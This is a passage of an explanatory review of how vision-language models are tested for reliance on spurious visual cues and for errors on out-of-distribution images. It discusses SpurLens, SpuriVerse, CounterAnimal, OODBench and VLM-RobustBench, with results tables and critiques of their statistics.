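The program measures the recall gap on photographs that contain the object and the false-alarm gap on photographs without it. For false alarms on COCO, the photographs come from the same broad group as the object, so questions about birds, for example, use pictures of other animals. The method also covers 100 ImageNet classes and the 15 classes of HardImageNet. Two members of the SpurLens team and another researcher compiled HardImageNet in 2022 from ImageNet objects with strong spurious cues, such as dog sleds and hockey pucks.

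The detector seems good enough for this purpose. When people checked images for the cue themselves, they agreed with the detector on 93% of the COCO images and 90% of the ImageNet images. Across 20 pairs of object and cue, the recall gaps based on human labels had a correlation of 0.99 with those based on the detector.

### Results for five models

On COCO, all five models recognised fewer objects when the cue was missing and reported more absent objects when it was there:

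| Model | Recall, with cue | Recall, no cue | False alarms, with cue | False alarms, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The Qwen3.5 row above differs from the one in the paper, which almost certainly swaps the model's COCO and ImageNet results. The paper prints the figures above under ImageNet and gives the COCO results as 96.9% and 86.4% for recall and 6.8% and 0.3% for false alarms. In the paper's results by object, however, Qwen3.5's gaps on COCO average about 13.6 points for recall and 16.5 for false alarms. Those averages fit the figures above and are too large for the ones printed under COCO.

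With this correction, the cue multiplied the false-alarm rate by about 5 to 10 on COCO and by 18 to 26 on ImageNet. The ImageNet ratios are larger mainly because the rates without the cue were only 0.2% to 1.0%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest ratio, 26, but its false-alarm rate with the cue was only 5.2%, the lowest of the five.

The averages hide large differences between objects. For zebras and giraffes, no model had a gap of either kind above 3 points. But LLaVA's false-alarm gap was 83 points for potted plants, with a vase as the cue, and 65 points for skis, with snow pants as the cue.

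The effect also appears in free descriptions. When Qwen2-VL described COCO images that lacked the object, it mentioned the object in 8.8% of images with the cue and 1.4% of images without the cue.

### The largest of many gaps

These averages are too high, because SpurLens tests many cues for each object and keeps the one with the largest gap. Some of the gaps will be large by chance. Suppose that a model recognises 88% of the objects and that no cue has any effect. The gap between two random groups of 100 images then has a standard deviation of

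√(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points,

and the largest of 16 such gaps is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above zero, or 8 points.

Hosseini and colleagues measured this effect for four of the models. They put the images in random order 16 times, kept the largest recall gap, and averaged the result over 16 repetitions. For HardImageNet, they also computed the gap with the dataset's original ranking, whose makers had used human help and a different network:

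| Model | COCO, chosen cue | COCO, random | HardImageNet, chosen cue | HardImageNet, random | HardImageNet, original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 9.1 | 6.3 |

More than half of each COCO gap could thus come from picking the largest of 16 random gaps. Subtracting the random figure would not give the true gap, however, because a cue with a strong effect usually has the largest gap without much help from chance. Hosseini and colleagues use the random figures to show that chance alone can't explain their results, and they succeed for COCO.

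The original HardImageNet ranking is better evidence of the size of the effect. It gives one fixed order of the images for each object, so the expected gap is zero if the cues don't matter. The actual gaps were 6 to 12 points. Spurious ImageNet, a 2023 collection, provides a similar check for false alarms. For each of 100 classes, it has 75 images that show a known cue but not the object. The four models predicted the object in 3–13% of these images and in 0.3–2.2% of random ones, or 5 to 11 times as often when the cue was present. The cues therefore do affect the models, but less than the headline figures suggest. An evaluator who wants to keep the automatic search could choose the cue on one half of the images and measure its gap on the other half.

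### Other differences between the photographs

SpurLens compares different photographs, and those with the cue may differ from those without it in other ways. The strongest cue for a dog was usually a collar, with recall gaps of 14 to 30 points, but a collar is visible mainly when the dog is close to the camera and facing it. For trucks, the gap reached 52 points with a trailer hitch, which is visible only in a fairly close view. Some of the gap must come from small and half-hidden objects, which are hard to recognise in any surroundings. Comparing two versions of the same picture would reduce this problem, which is why benchmarks such as Causal-HalBench use edited images.

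Because the object is absent, a poor view of it can't explain a false-alarm gap, but wrong labels can. Hosseini and colleagues left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because the COCO annotators had missed so many of them, and the annotators probably missed other everyday things too. Qwen3.5's largest false-alarm gaps were for books in rooms with a rug (69 points) and cups in pictures with fruit (64 points), and some of these may well have been real books and cups that the annotators hadn't labeled.

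Measured reliance on a cue can also depend on how the object is defined. Llama and LLaVA reported a sandwich 68 and 67 points more often when mustard was in the picture. Mustard in a COCO picture without a sandwich is most likely on a hot dog, and people disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich.

### Removing the object and blanking the image

Hosseini and colleagues then removed the object from photographs in HardImageNet and COCO. Both datasets mark which pixels belong to the object, so the researchers could delete every patch that touched it before the vision encoder processed the image. The models still often reported the object. On COCO, the rates were 35–40% with the spurious cue and 15–16% without it. On HardImageNet, they were 32–50% with the cue and 20–37% without it.

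These rates are much higher than for natural photographs without the object, and the researchers suggest that this is because the cut-up images are out of distribution. Another reason is that the rest of the picture still contains strong evidence of the deleted object. If someone deletes the bat from a photograph of a batter in mid-swing, the pose makes it almost certain that there was a bat. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether the image contains a bat is wrong, although its answer is a reasonable guess about the original scene.

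On completely black images, Llama and Qwen2-VL still answered "yes" 4–7% of the time, while LLaVA never did. A black image contains no visual cue, so these answers must come from the question or from a general bias toward "yes". Text can also contain spurious cues. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Devil Is in the Details* that reward models, which score other models' answers during training, learned such cues from the wording alone. The reward models' accuracy was 91.4% on familiar kinds of data and 68.1% on unfamiliar ones.

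### Testing the encoder alone

To check whether the language model caused the bias, Hosseini and colleagues tested the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL alone. They averaged its patch vectors for each image and trained a simple classifier for each HardImageNet object. In one such test, the average recall gap was about 8 points, compared with 6 for the complete model on the same ranking. They describe the encoder as "largely responsible" for the bias in one place and partially responsible in another.

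The weaker conclusion is safer because the classifiers learned from HardImageNet photographs, in which the cues usually accompany the objects, so they could pick up the cues even if the encoder represented every object perfectly. Averaging the patches also mixes the few that show a small hockey puck with the many that show ice. The classifiers' gaps also did not closely match the full model's across objects (the correlation was 0.25, or 0.48 by rank).

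### Warning the model about misleading cues

Five prompting strategies had mixed effects. One took a majority vote over three wordings. Another asked for a description of the image before the question. A third asked the model to describe everything and beware of misleading backgrounds, and the last two named either all the suspected cues or only the strongest one. The table shows the second and third of these for two models, using HardImageNet for recall and Spurious ImageNet for false alarms:

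| Model and prompt | Recall, with cue | Recall, no cue | False alarms, with cue | False alarms, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, plain question | 98.1% | 91.9% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, description first | 95.2% | 82.3% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, warned of backgrounds | 97.5% | 89.3% | 16.4% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6, plain question | 91.4% | 85.2% | 12.5% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6, description first | 89.3% | 72.0% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
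| LLaVA-1.6, warned of backgrounds | 99.2% | 91.2% | 24.6% | 5.8% |

Asking for a description first more than halved the false alarms that the cue caused, but it doubled Qwen2-VL's recall gap and nearly tripled LLaVA's. These models may have answered "no" whenever their own description left the object out. Llama did better with this prompt, as its false alarms with the cue fell from 11.0% to 7.6% and its recall hardly changed. The general warning backfired in all three models, perhaps because asking a model to describe all objects and look for details encourages it to find them. Naming all the suspected cues had the largest side effect. It lowered Llama's false alarms with the cue from 11.0% to 4.8%, but cut its recall from 95.1% to 73.3% with the cue and from 84.7% to 63.2% without it. Only the majority vote improved nearly all the results, though the gains were slight.

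### SpuriVerse: starting from real mistakes

SpurLens can find only cues that GPT-4 suggests for objects that the evaluator has chosen. An earlier benchmark, *MM-SpuBench* (2024), asked models directly which of four features best identifies an object, three of them spurious. A model can fail that question and still recognise the object by the right feature, as Yang and colleagues point out. Their SpuriVerse starts from actual errors and works back to the cue, in five steps:

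1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o then looked for errors that a spurious cue could explain and proposed the cues, which left 1,717 questions. Two of the researchers reviewed these and accepted 194.
3. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without it. For the weather question, both scenes are sunny but only one contains an umbrella.
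4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that they matched.
5. The researchers kept a question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the ten pictures with the cue than on the ten without it.

This left 124 questions, each with its own cue and ten synthetic pictures that contain it. These questions make up 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share of errors due to spurious cues may be higher, because the procedure discards every case it can't confirm.

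The fifth step is the most valuable because it tests the cue itself, while the first steps only produce a plausible explanation for an error. But ten pictures per group is a small sample. If a model has an even chance of being right on every picture, with or without the cue, it will pass the test 13% of the time. With three such models, independent of each other, at least one will pass 35% of the time. Since 124 of the 194 candidates passed, chance can't account for most of them, but some of the cues may be harmless.

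Not all of these cases involve spurious cues in the usual sense. About a third involve objects that often appear together, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking. In the largest group (37%), the model answered about the most eye-catching thing in the picture, such as a person jumping in the middle when the question was about someone sitting in the corner. Other cases involve look-alikes, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person.

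### The scores of 15 models

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original questions, on the synthetic pictures with the cue, and on 1,240 ordinary questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original questions | Synthetic pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
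| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.1% | 45.0% | 80.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.5% | 36.7% | 79.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 71.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.1% | 35.9% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1% | 43.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 25.3% | 29.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
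| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8% | 40.2% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |

GPT-4o comes last on the original questions because they were chosen from those it had answered wrongly. It scores above zero only because it doesn't always repeat its mistakes. It comes third on the synthetic pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of their paper that starting from one model's errors can favour cues close to that model's training data.

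The other 14 models also scored below chance on the original questions, so the tempting answers that misled GPT-4o usually misled them too. The models therefore share these weaknesses, but the scores don't show how common such errors are. Questions that GPT-4o got wrong are probably harder in other ways, so the drop in score from ordinary questions doesn't measure the effect of the cue alone, contrary to what the paper suggests. A fairer comparison would be with questions that GPT-4o got wrong for reasons unrelated to a cue.

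The ranking is unreliable. With 124 questions, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Between the first version of the paper and the published one, Llama-3.2-11B's score fell from 37.9% to 25.3%, and LLaVA-1.6's rose from 15.3% to 29.7%.

### Training on misleading pictures

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to resist cues that it has not met in training. They divided the 124 kinds of cue at random, used 70% for training and 10% for choosing the best version, and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with five different splits. The averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

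| Training data | Original questions, unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original questions | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

After training on the synthetic pictures, Llama-3.2-11B improved from 41.6% to 80.0% but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions. Training on ordinary questions had little effect on either model, so the gains and losses come from the misleading pictures rather than from additional training.

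The paper suggests that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene and that they had needed their shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. A simpler explanation is that the models may have learned to avoid the most tempting answer, since the cue points to a wrong answer in every training example that has one. This would help them on new questions of this type and hurt them wherever the tempting answer is right. Testing the models on pictures in which the cue points to the correct answer could separate the two explanations.

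Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often such questions occur. The synthetic pictures gained Qwen 43.2 points on misleading questions and cost it 14.0 on ordinary ones. It comes out ahead only if misleading questions make up more than

14.0 / (43.2 + 14.0) ≈ 24%

of all questions. With the mixed training, the threshold is about 19%. In the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues searched, confirmed cases made up 0.2%.

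A prompt was less effective but required far fewer resources. It instructed the model to describe any spurious features in the image and then answer without using them. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 42% on the original questions and fell only two points on ordinary ones. Qwen's score rose from 38% to 52% on the original questions and by two points on ordinary ones. These results are better than those Hosseini and colleagues got from their warnings. On SpuriVerse, however, the cue always points to a wrong answer, so any instruction to distrust cues will help.

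### When context is legitimate evidence

A spurious gap is not always a fault, because context is often good evidence. Suppose that one street photograph in five contains a hydrant but only one warehouse photograph in a thousand does. A blurred red shape, 20 times as likely to appear if there is a hydrant, then gives odds of

- 1/4 × 20, or 5 to 1 in favour of a hydrant, in the street;
- 1/999 × 20, or about 50 to 1 against, in the warehouse.

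An ideal observer would answer "yes" in the street and "no" in the warehouse, and an evaluator would record a large gap. If the photograph is sharp, the visible details might be 100,000 times as likely with a hydrant as without one. This evidence outweighs the warehouse setting, making the odds there 100 to 1 in favour of a hydrant. The ideal observer then answers "yes" in both places, and the gap disappears.

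A gap on clear images, which people can judge easily, is much better evidence of a fault than a gap on blurred or crowded ones. ORIC, the test of objects that don't fit their scene, comes closer to this standard than SpurLens because people could answer nearly all of the questions its makers checked.

Context can also mislead a model used somewhere new. Yang and colleagues mention pneumonia detectors that may rely on metal tokens in chest X-rays. Such a token can help predict the diagnosis in the hospitals that supplied the training data but be useless in another hospital. Even an ideal observer would make this mistake if it applied the odds it had learned in the training hospitals to the new one. CounterAnimal tests for a related problem by comparing photographs of animals against common and uncommon backgrounds.

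The umbrella in the sunshine is a clearer case because the picture shows the weather directly. Yang and colleagues describe such correlations as "not necessarily irrelevant" but not reliable in general.

### Newer and larger models

The results do not show steady improvement in newer models. Between Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, the recall gap fell from 15.2 to 13.8 points on COCO but rose from 6.7 to 10.5 on ImageNet. False alarms with the cue rose from 13.5% to 18.8% on COCO and fell from 12.1% to 6.8% on ImageNet. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their figures to compare models directly because the chosen cues differ between models.

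They also ran SpurLens on a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Its largest recall gaps averaged 10.6 points across twelve of the HardImageNet objects, against 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The random rankings alone gave GPT-4o-mini an average of 9.1 points on this dataset, so the newer model's true gap could be quite small. Its measured gap was still 23 points for the gymnastic horizontal bar, with a foam pit as the cue.

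*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis and Kompatsiaris, 2026) compared 194 models of the CLIP type, which match images with text but don't write answers. The rank correlation between a model's scale and its performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender, and 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model about the type of car. Larger models thus tended to do better, but size made almost no difference when two cues were misleading at once. Training data had a more consistent effect, and carefully selected data improved results by up to 25% over unselected data at a similar scale.

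The older tests show that progress is possible on particular cues. On CelebA, the 2019 classifier got only 41% of its worst group right, while Qwen2-VL recognised 97% of blond men and 98% of blond women without training for the task. On Waterbirds, Qwen2-VL correctly identified 96% of landbirds against land backgrounds but only 64% against water. Some of these errors may occur because the pasted pictures look artificial.

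## Measuring errors on images unlike the training data

An image is out of distribution only relative to a particular set of training data. Most developers of vision-language models don't disclose their training data, which probably includes a large part of the public web. It is therefore hard for an outsider to know whether a model's training data included even an unusual scene, such as a fire hydrant in a warehouse. An evaluator has to specify how the test images are unusual, then look for evidence that the training data contained few like them.

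Images can be unusual in at least five respects:

| What changes | Example | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | a blurred photograph of a dog | ImageNet-C |
| Style | a pencil drawing of a dog | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| Viewpoint | a chair seen from below | ObjectNet |
| Setting | a polar bear on grass | CounterAnimal |
| Subject | a kind of object missing from the training data | none that suits every model |

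In the first four rows, the picture changes but the right answer is still "dog", "chair" or "polar bear". Statisticians call this covariate shift. A new subject is a semantic shift, because the right answer is also new. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that semantic shift is hard to define for vision-language models, because web text has no fixed list of categories that a new object could fall outside.

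### ImageNet-C and effective robustness

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, deals with image quality. It applies noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage to ordinary ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Some kinds of damage are harder than others for every model, so the benchmark compares each model's errors with those of a reference model, the early network AlexNet. For a kind of damage c, the corruption error is

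CE(c) = Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E_ref(c, s),

where E(c, s) is the model's error rate at severity s and E_ref is the reference model's. If a model's error rates at three levels are 20%, 30% and 40%, and the reference model's are 40%, 60% and 80%, the corruption error is 90/180, or 50%. The average over all kinds of damage is the mean corruption error.

Changes of style and viewpoint can lower accuracy more than damage of this kind. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports results for ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The model correctly classified 77.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, 39.8% of the paintings, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R, 36.6% of ObjectNet and 27.6% of the sketches. It scored 4.5% on ImageNet-A, but that set was built from photographs that a similar classifier got wrong.

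A model that does better on sketches may simply be better at everything. Effective robustness corrects for this by subtracting the accuracy that one would expect:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β is a curve fitted to many standard classifiers. Suppose that the curve predicts 36% on sketches for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 76%, and 47% for one with 85%. A model that scores 76% on photographs and 60% on sketches then has an effective robustness of 24 points. If further training on ImageNet raises its ordinary accuracy to 85% and lowers its score on sketches to 59%, its effective robustness drops to 12 points. It has barely got worse at sketches, but it has lost half of its advantage over standard classifiers of the same ordinary accuracy.

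Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that zero-shot CLIP models, which use no labelled ImageNet examples, shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. A version fitted to 16 labelled ImageNet examples per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust to shift, perhaps because it had learned regularities peculiar to ImageNet.

### Did CLIP's training data resemble the tests?

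Sketches are out of distribution for a classifier trained only on ImageNet photographs, but hardly for CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web, where drawings are common. Researchers in two studies therefore retrained CLIP models on data they controlled.

The 2023 study of train-test similarity started with 200 million pairs of images and captions from LAION, a public collection. For each test set, the researchers removed the most similar training images until those left were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's own training images are. They then trained a new CLIP model on the remaining data. The largest relative drops in accuracy were 11.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 6.0% on ImageNet-R, so a score of 50% on sketches would fall to about 44%. Training images that closely resemble the test images therefore seem to explain only a small part of CLIP's gain.

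But removing the closest matches still leaves many other drawings in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) went further by separating natural photographs from renditions. The researchers trained about 28 CLIP models on different subsets of the same collection and tested them on each style separately. They concluded that a significant part of CLIP's performance comes from training examples in the same style as the test. This is compatible with the earlier result, since CLIP can recognize a sketched violin without having seen a near-copy and still benefit from having seen many sketches.

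The reason a model can read sketches matters for predicting how it will perform on kinds of images that the web lacks, such as the output of a new medical scanner, though it makes no difference to someone using the model on sketches. CLIP's results on sketches are weak evidence of how well it would read those scans.

### CounterAnimal and the choice of test images

The older test sets were also designed around the errors of ImageNet classifiers, and CLIP may make different ones. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced CounterAnimal to test CLIP's own reliance on backgrounds. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it covers 45 kinds of animal that also occur in ImageNet, using photographs from the nature app iNaturalist, with poor or ambiguous pictures removed by hand. One group of photographs shows each animal in a common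 setting, such as a polar bear on snow, and the other shows it in a less usual but still plausible one, such as on grass.

CLIP models with different designs and training data all did notably worse on the unusual backgrounds, but they had a limited effect on ImageNet classifiers. This is the reverse of the earlier finding. Wang, Lin and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that matching images with captions gives no extra protection against spurious cues, though they found that larger models and better training data helped.

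The comparison with ImageNet classifiers is less fair than it looks. Reading notes on the paper, *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), describe the common group as pictures that CLIP gets right and the other group as pictures it is likely to get wrong. If CLIP's errors helped decide which backgrounds went into each group, the selection itself would cause part of CLIP's large drop in accuracy, and a different kind of model would show a smaller drop. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on a different set of misleading pictures, including 50 known quirks of ImageNet. On that set, CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous names ("crane" can be a bird or a machine) and with writing in the image. Which type of model seems to rely more on spurious cues may therefore depend on which model's errors were used to choose the test pictures.

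In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the influence of the background by cutting each image into its separate objects, placing each on plain grey and classifying it alone. This improved results on several image sets with misleading backgrounds, including CounterAnimal. However, one of their ways of choosing among the cut-outs uses the correct label, which a deployed system wouldn't have, so its results show what a perfect choice of object would achieve.

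The photographs in CounterAnimal's two groups may also differ in more than their backgrounds. A cleaner test would keep the object and change only the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes such a benchmark, with 33 classes from African elephant to warplane. It combines every class with every background, such as snow, desert or a room, so that no class has easier backgrounds than another. Generated backgrounds may look artificial, however, which was also a concern with the pasted birds in Waterbirds.

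### How OODBench sorts its images

For OODBench, which tests models that answer questions about images, Lin and colleagues tried to find out-of-distribution items automatically. They took images from COCO, LVIS (which labels everyday scenes in finer detail) and two collections of street scenes for self-driving cars. They then used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each labelled object's name fits its image. Each model flags an object if the score is below 0.05 or if another category scores higher. Objects that both models flag make up the hard set, and objects that only one flags make up the easier set. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions.

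The justification comes from how CLIP trains. When one of several captions is the real one for an image x, Bayes' rule makes the probability that it is caption c proportional to p(c | x) / p(c). An ideally trained model's score is therefore

f(x, c) = τ log [p(c | x) / p(c)] + b(x),

where τ is a constant and b(x) is the same for every caption. A low score means that the image makes the caption hardly more likely than it was already.

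That score measures evidence, which can be weak even when an object is familiar. A distant car on an ordinary street gets a low score, although pictures of streets with distant cars are common. The other rule is broader still. Taken literally, it flags every object in a picture except the highest-scoring one, so a cup beside a person would count as out of distribution whenever "person" scores higher. Lin and colleagues accept much of this. Their definition explicitly includes objects that are peripheral to the scene, reasoning that captions rarely mention them and models therefore learn little about them.

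For each object, the benchmark has one question on whether the image contains it and another on whether the image does not contain it. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Accuracy, unflagged | Accuracy, one flag | Accuracy, both flags | Recall, unflagged | Recall, both flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% | 93.1% | 65.9% |
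| Llama-3.2-11B | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 94.7% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% | 93.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 88.3% | 49.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 93.3% | 57.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% |

The paper almost certainly swaps precision and recall for Qwen2.5-VL, since the two figures are consistent with the model's accuracy only when reversed. The table above has the corrected figures.

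The accuracy figures partly measure how well a model handles the word "not". On the hard set, LLaVA-NeXT answered "yes" to 41.5% of the questions asking whether an object was present, and its precision implies that it answered "yes" to only about 15% of those asking whether the object was missing. It must therefore have contradicted itself on at least 43% of the objects by answering "no" to both questions. On unflagged objects, it also answered "yes" to about 15% of the negative questions, so its whole drop in accuracy comes from the positive question. Recall is the better guide here because it uses only the positive question, and it shows that the models miss a far larger share of flagged objects than of unflagged ones.

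Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini's accuracy on the hard set rose from 63.5% to 73.5%, but GPT-4o's accuracy on unflagged objects fell from 92.0% to 78.1%.

### When sorting by error makes a result circular

A test set made from one model's failures will usually be hard for other models too, whether or not the difficulty has anything to do with their training data. Suppose that 20 of 100 objects are hard to see because they are small or hidden, and that every model misses half of these and 5% of the others, with errors that are otherwise independent. The first model misses 14 objects, 10 of them hard. A second model misses about 37% of those 14 but only 10% of the remaining 86. This 27-point gap arises because some objects are harder to see, and it would appear even if both models had trained on thousands of similar pictures.

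Lin and colleagues argue that their items are still out of distribution. They sorted COCO's training images in the same way and checked the training data of 50 open models that publish data lists. For 49 models, they were confident that the training text mentioned the flagged object for no more than 5% of the flagged pairs. With a 2% limit, the number fell to 27. From the 49, they infer that at least 89% of comparable models would meet the 5% limit.

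This is evidence that training texts seldom mention the flagged objects. But the models had trained on COCO's images, so the scenes were familiar even if the text left out those objects. The estimate of 89% also treats the 50 models as independent, though they belong to about a dozen series whose members share much of their data. Only two of the ten models in the main test, both InternVL models, come from series in this analysis.

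The training data of closed models such as GPT-4o is secret, so Lin and colleagues use the drop in accuracy itself as a sign that items are out of distribution for these models. They test whether the drop is greater than zero and similar in size to that of open models. Citing the same drop as proof that closed models do badly on out-of-distribution images would therefore be circular.

Lin and colleagues also replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other scoring models, GroupViT and LiT, and the accuracy of four vision-language models changed by at most 2.2 points. The items are evidently not specific to CLIP, but the replacements also learned to match images with text, and they too have difficulty with a distant car. The number of scoring models mattered more. Accuracy was highest with one, lowest with two, and rose again with three or four. Lin and colleagues chose two because they thought the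 resulting items were closest to what is out of distribution for large models. They judged this by the vision-language models' accuracy, so they in effect chose the version on which those models did worst.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by sorting images by background, camera, date or another property that doesn't depend on a model's answers. Comparing objects of similar size also helps, as it does with ORIC, the earlier test of objects that don't fit their scene.

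### Forty-nine ways to spoil a picture

Distorting a picture avoids this kind of selection, because the evaluator chooses the distortion before any model answers. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) extended ImageNet-C's approach to vision-language models. They used 42 distortions at three levels of severity and seven more that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. They tested 11 open models on 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, the harder test of college subjects that models can partly answer without images.

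Most of the distortions did little harm. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores on MMBench by 0.3 points. But "glass blur" at its lowest level lowered the scores of nine models by an average of 8.1 points, and enlarging the picture sixfold lowered each of their scores by between 26 and 34 points. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models perform well under changes of colour and noise but badly under changes to the spatial structure. They suggest that spatial changes disturb the small patches into which a vision encoder cuts the image.

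The assigned severity levels were a poor guide to how much a distortion lowered scores. In 30% of the cases on MMBench, a higher level lowered scores less than a lower one. The clearest example was glass blur, which cost the Qwen3-VL models 7.0 points at the low level and 4.1 at the high level. Glass blur moves neighbouring pixels around and then blurs the result. Higher levels strengthen only the blur, which may reduce the effect by smoothing over the scrambled pixels.

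The table shows MMBench results for the nine models that answered without reasoning first. The average drops are calculated from other figures in the paper. A drop counts as large here if it exceeds a tenth of the model's accuracy on the original pictures.

| Model | Accuracy, original pictures | Average drop (points) | Settings with a large drop | Original error relative to Gemma's | Mean corruption error |
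|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 1.9 | 3.8% | 79% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 2.5 | 5.3% | 67% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 | 3.8% | 63% | 62.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 | 9.8% | 93% | 98.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 3.3 | 8.3% | 74% | 81.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 2.7 | 9.0% | 91% | 92.0% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 2.4 | 4.5% | 78% | 79.2% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 | 4.5% | 79% | 78.2% |
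| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 2.8 | 8.3% | 100% | 100% |

Larger models were not always more robust. Qwen3-VL-4B had as few large drops as the 30B model, and fewer than any InternVL model up to 14 billion parameters. Within each series, the average drop on MMBench shrank slightly with size, by 0.4 to 1.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but on MMMU-Pro it grew with size in the Qwen series. These trends are rough because they are based on only two or three sizes per series and a few hundred questions, but they give little reason to expect that increasing model size alone will remove the problem.

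The last two columns show a weakness of the mean corruption error, which uses Gemma as the reference here. Qwen3-VL-30B's score of 62.9% makes it look much more robust than Gemma, largely because it already made only 63% as many errors on the original pictures. The two columns nearly agree for most of the models, so the score largely reflects their accuracy on the original pictures. InternVL3.5-8B loses more accuracy to the distortions than Gemma does and still gets a better score.

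### Would people also fail?

Some of the drops in VLM-RobustBench may not be errors, because the answer key stays the same when the images are altered. Turning pictures upside down lowered the models' scores by an average of 10.3 points, mirroring them by 6.9 and inverting their colours by 10.1. If a question asks which object is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer, and a model that answers correctly for the new picture is marked wrong. The same happens if a question asks for the colour of a car and the photograph's colours have been inverted.

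Results from the sixfold enlargement are also hard to interpret without knowing how much of the picture was cropped. An enlarged picture that isn't cropped still contains the whole scene, and a person would have no trouble with it. If a program crops it to its original size, only 1/36 of the scene remains, and nobody could answer most questions about it. A drop of 30 points could therefore be a serious fault in the model or a fair response to missing evidence.

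Saxena and colleagues report no human scores, so we can't settle such cases from their results. Testing people on even a small sample of the altered pictures would show how much of each drop is avoidable. People also do worse on heavily degraded pictures, so they should get the same questions and the same altered images as the models.

### Absolute and relative losses

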